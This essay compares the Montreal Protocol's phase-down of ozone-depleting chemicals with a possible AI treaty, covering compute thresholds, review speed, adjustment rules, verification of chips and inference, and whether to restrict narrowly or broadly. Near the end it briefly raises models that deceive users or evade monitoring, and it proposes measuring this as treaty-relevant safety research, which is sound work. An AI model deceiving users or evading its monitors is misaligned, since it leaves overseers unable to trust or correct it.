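This definition would cover methods not yet invented. But nobody can reliably tell from a training plan what a model will be able to do, the way a chemist can tell from a molecule's formula whether it is a fully halogenated CFC. The definition would also cover many models of uncertain danger, since almost any strong model might become dangerous with enough modification. It would be more useful for deciding which models need testing than for banning a training run in advance.

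### An end date for the bridge

Because HCFCs had no early limits, companies in developing countries built factories that the Multilateral Fund later had to help convert. In an AI treaty, the equivalent of an HCFC would be a method that governments leave unrestricted because it seems safer or because restricting it would cost too much. That method would be reinforcement learning by default under a perplexity limit, and inference on existing models under the plan that Barnett describes.

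A treaty could make such a permission expire on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it, so that companies would know not to rely on it indefinitely. Finke discusses fixed dates for ending restrictions, rather than permissions, and finds that they are easy to verify and have good precedents. Their weakness is that developers can prepare for them. Developers would have a reason to train as much as possible before a permission expired, much as developing countries benefited from increasing their HCFC totals before their late base year.

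That rush would do more lasting damage with AI than it did with HCFCs. HCFCs break down in the air after production stops, but a trained model does not decay, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Barnett says the leading downloadable models are about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and thinks proving to other states that every copy of a model is gone is probably infeasible. An end date can therefore stop new training, but governments cannot rely on it to remove models that companies have already released. The date would have to come before a method produced dangerous models, which requires a forecast that governments did not need for HCFCs.

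### Reviews that keep up

The Protocol's four-year review cycle would be much too slow for a limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows what these rates, and one in between, would do to a fixed limit.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction after four years | Time until half the compute is enough |
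| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 13 million-fold | 2 months |

The highest rates may not last for four years, but a review every six months would be reasonable even at the lowest. A threefold improvement each year would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 340 over 5.3 years, the time between the 1987 signing and the first limit on methyl chloroform.

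AI training methods can also change between treaty reviews. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning. If experts had set a limit on pre-training a year earlier, it would not have covered reinforcement learning.

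A formula could lower the limit automatically between reviews, so a missed meeting would do less harm. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU AI Act, but Ansari notes that the law does not specify such a formula. Experts would still need to check the formula, because it could be wrong. If it assumed a threefold yearly improvement and the true rate was tenfold, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years.

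The questions put to the experts also matter. Finke warns that states may reject a council's overall judgement of AI risk because they weigh unemployment, military threats and extinction differently. The ozone panels were asked narrower questions, such as what a chemical's ODP was or whether substitutes existed. Pachocki's proposal contains a roughly similar question, which is whether developers have a successor to the tools they now partly rely on to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He suggests that they should have one before they cross a limit.

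### Tightening without another ratification

A fixed limit on AI loses its effect quickly, so an AI treaty would need something like the Protocol's adjustments, which bind every party without ratification.

The Scher draft allows changes to its compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues would give control to a small executive council, initially the United States and China, because a treaty is more flexible when fewer parties have to agree. This would be faster than the ozone system, which requires separate majorities of developing countries and other parties. It would also mean asking every other member to accept limits set by two rivals.

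Governments might hesitate to join on those terms. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an AI treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and recommends letting them withdraw at four months' notice. If the treaty also adopted the Protocol's six-month wait before an adjustment takes effect, a state could leave before a tighter limit applied to it. That would make some governments more willing to join, but a large AI power could block almost any change by threatening to leave.

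Governments had listed HCFCs only for reporting, so they needed a new amendment to limit them. An AI treaty could avoid this by listing inference and reinforcement learning from the start and stating that the parties may later limit them by adjustment. Governments could agree to this before agreeing on any numerical limits, although some would resist giving up their veto in advance.

### No stable exchange rate

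Ozone depletion potentials (ODPs) described a physical process, so governments could use them to add up quantities of different chemicals. Scientists revised the estimates, but the changes were modest for most long-lived gases.

No comparable rate exists for the routes to AI capability. GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. o3's log-perplexity differed from GPT-4o's by only 0.002, but it scored 22 points higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

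The conversion rate between training and inference compute also depends on how people use the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did enough extra work on each answer. Suppose that extra work raises the compute per answer from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The smaller training run then saves compute overall as long as the model gives fewer than about a billion answers. A company whose popular chatbot gives more answers than that would use more compute in total, while someone who needs a thousand answers about how to build a weapon would use about a hundredth as much, so no single conversion rate could suit both.

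A treaty could adopt a rough rate anyway, as the Protocol did, but companies might then shift their work to whichever route the rate undervalued. An error of 30% in the ODPs left limited room for this, but a hundredfold error would make the total almost meaningless. Separate limits for each route, like the Protocol's separate groups for CFCs and halons, would be safer, though somewhat less flexible.

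### Routes that strengthen each other

Chlorine from different gases largely adds up, so eliminating one source removes its share whatever happens to the others. AI methods can replace one another, but they can also increase each other's effect, since reinforcement learning may achieve more when it starts from a better pre-trained model.

A narrow AI limit could work better than a narrow ozone limit did, because a cap on pre-training might also slow reinforcement learning by leaving it without stronger models to start from. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much this would help. They think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

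Narrow limits also allow unused knowledge to build up. While a perplexity limit was in force, companies could keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them in a large model. If the limit ended, or a competitor stole the methods, progress could jump. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems with a pre-training limit. By contrast, the danger from CFCs mostly fell over time under the treaty, because the atmosphere slowly removed the chlorine.

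Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some build-up of this kind. The build-up does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. Governments could reduce it by raising the limit gradually or by restricting research on algorithms, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

### Nothing like chlorine in the air

Air samples let scientists check the ozone treaty without relying on companies or governments, which is how they noticed the unexplained rise in HCFC-141b. But scientists can still miss what their instruments record. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that NASA's satellites had recorded the thinning over Antarctica for years before anyone noticed, because software had flagged the unusual readings as errors.

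The closest equivalent in AI is testing released models. Anyone with access can give the same questions to models from different companies, and an index like Epoch AI's shows when progress accelerates. But these tests cannot cover a model that a company uses only internally, and they come after training, too late to prevent a dangerous model from being built. They also don't show which method made a model capable.

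Treaty inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing. Ansari's hardware study found that the tools most needed for this are the least mature. Meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Inspectors can detect a large data centre from its electricity use, but they can't tell from that whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Inference is no easier to police. Of the 20 methods for overseeing it that Ansari assessed in *Beyond Training*, 15 are already supported by commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state determined to evade it.

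### Start narrow or start broad?

The ozone treaty started narrow and expanded later, and Larsen and colleagues make a good case for starting narrow with AI. They consider a perplexity limit incomplete, open to gaming and worse than some alternatives, but would still welcome it if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Companies would have a working standard, obvious cheating would probably be caught, and later versions could cover post-training. On this view, the routes the standard misses are a reason to extend it rather than reject it, unless a weak standard would crowd out a better one.

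Barnett argues that a treaty should start broad because governments may not have time to correct an omission. His paper classifies several developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
| --- | --- |
| Companies find ways around chip monitoring | Yes |
| States refuse international inspection | Yes |
| AI chips spread beyond governments' ability to track them | With difficulty |
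| Developers learn to train large models across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Algorithms become more efficient | Almost impossible |
| New methods or more inference reduce the need for training | Almost impossible |
| Someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Two of the routes that a training limit leaves open are almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting early on measures that preserve governments' ability to intervene, which he expects to cost relatively little now. Davidmanheim would go much further and stop all training until companies had agreed on rules. Agreement on such a broad demand would be harder to reach, and waiting for it could leave every route unrestricted.

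The choice depends partly on whether the unrestricted route is safer than the restricted one. Switching from CFC-113 to methyl chloroform helped the ozone layer, but switching to carbon tetrachloride might have harmed it further. Kaplan fears that a perplexity limit could lead to a switch like the one to carbon tetrachloride, because reinforcement learning may be a more dangerous way to reach the same capability. Larsen and colleagues expect the limit to help on balance, even though it leaves post-training unrestricted.

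Neither side has published a direct measurement. Researchers could make one by taking models of similar capability, some with stronger pre-training and others with more reinforcement learning, and comparing how often each kind deceives users or evades monitoring. The leading companies probably already have suitable models, and a treaty could require them to run the comparison before governments decide which route to limit first.
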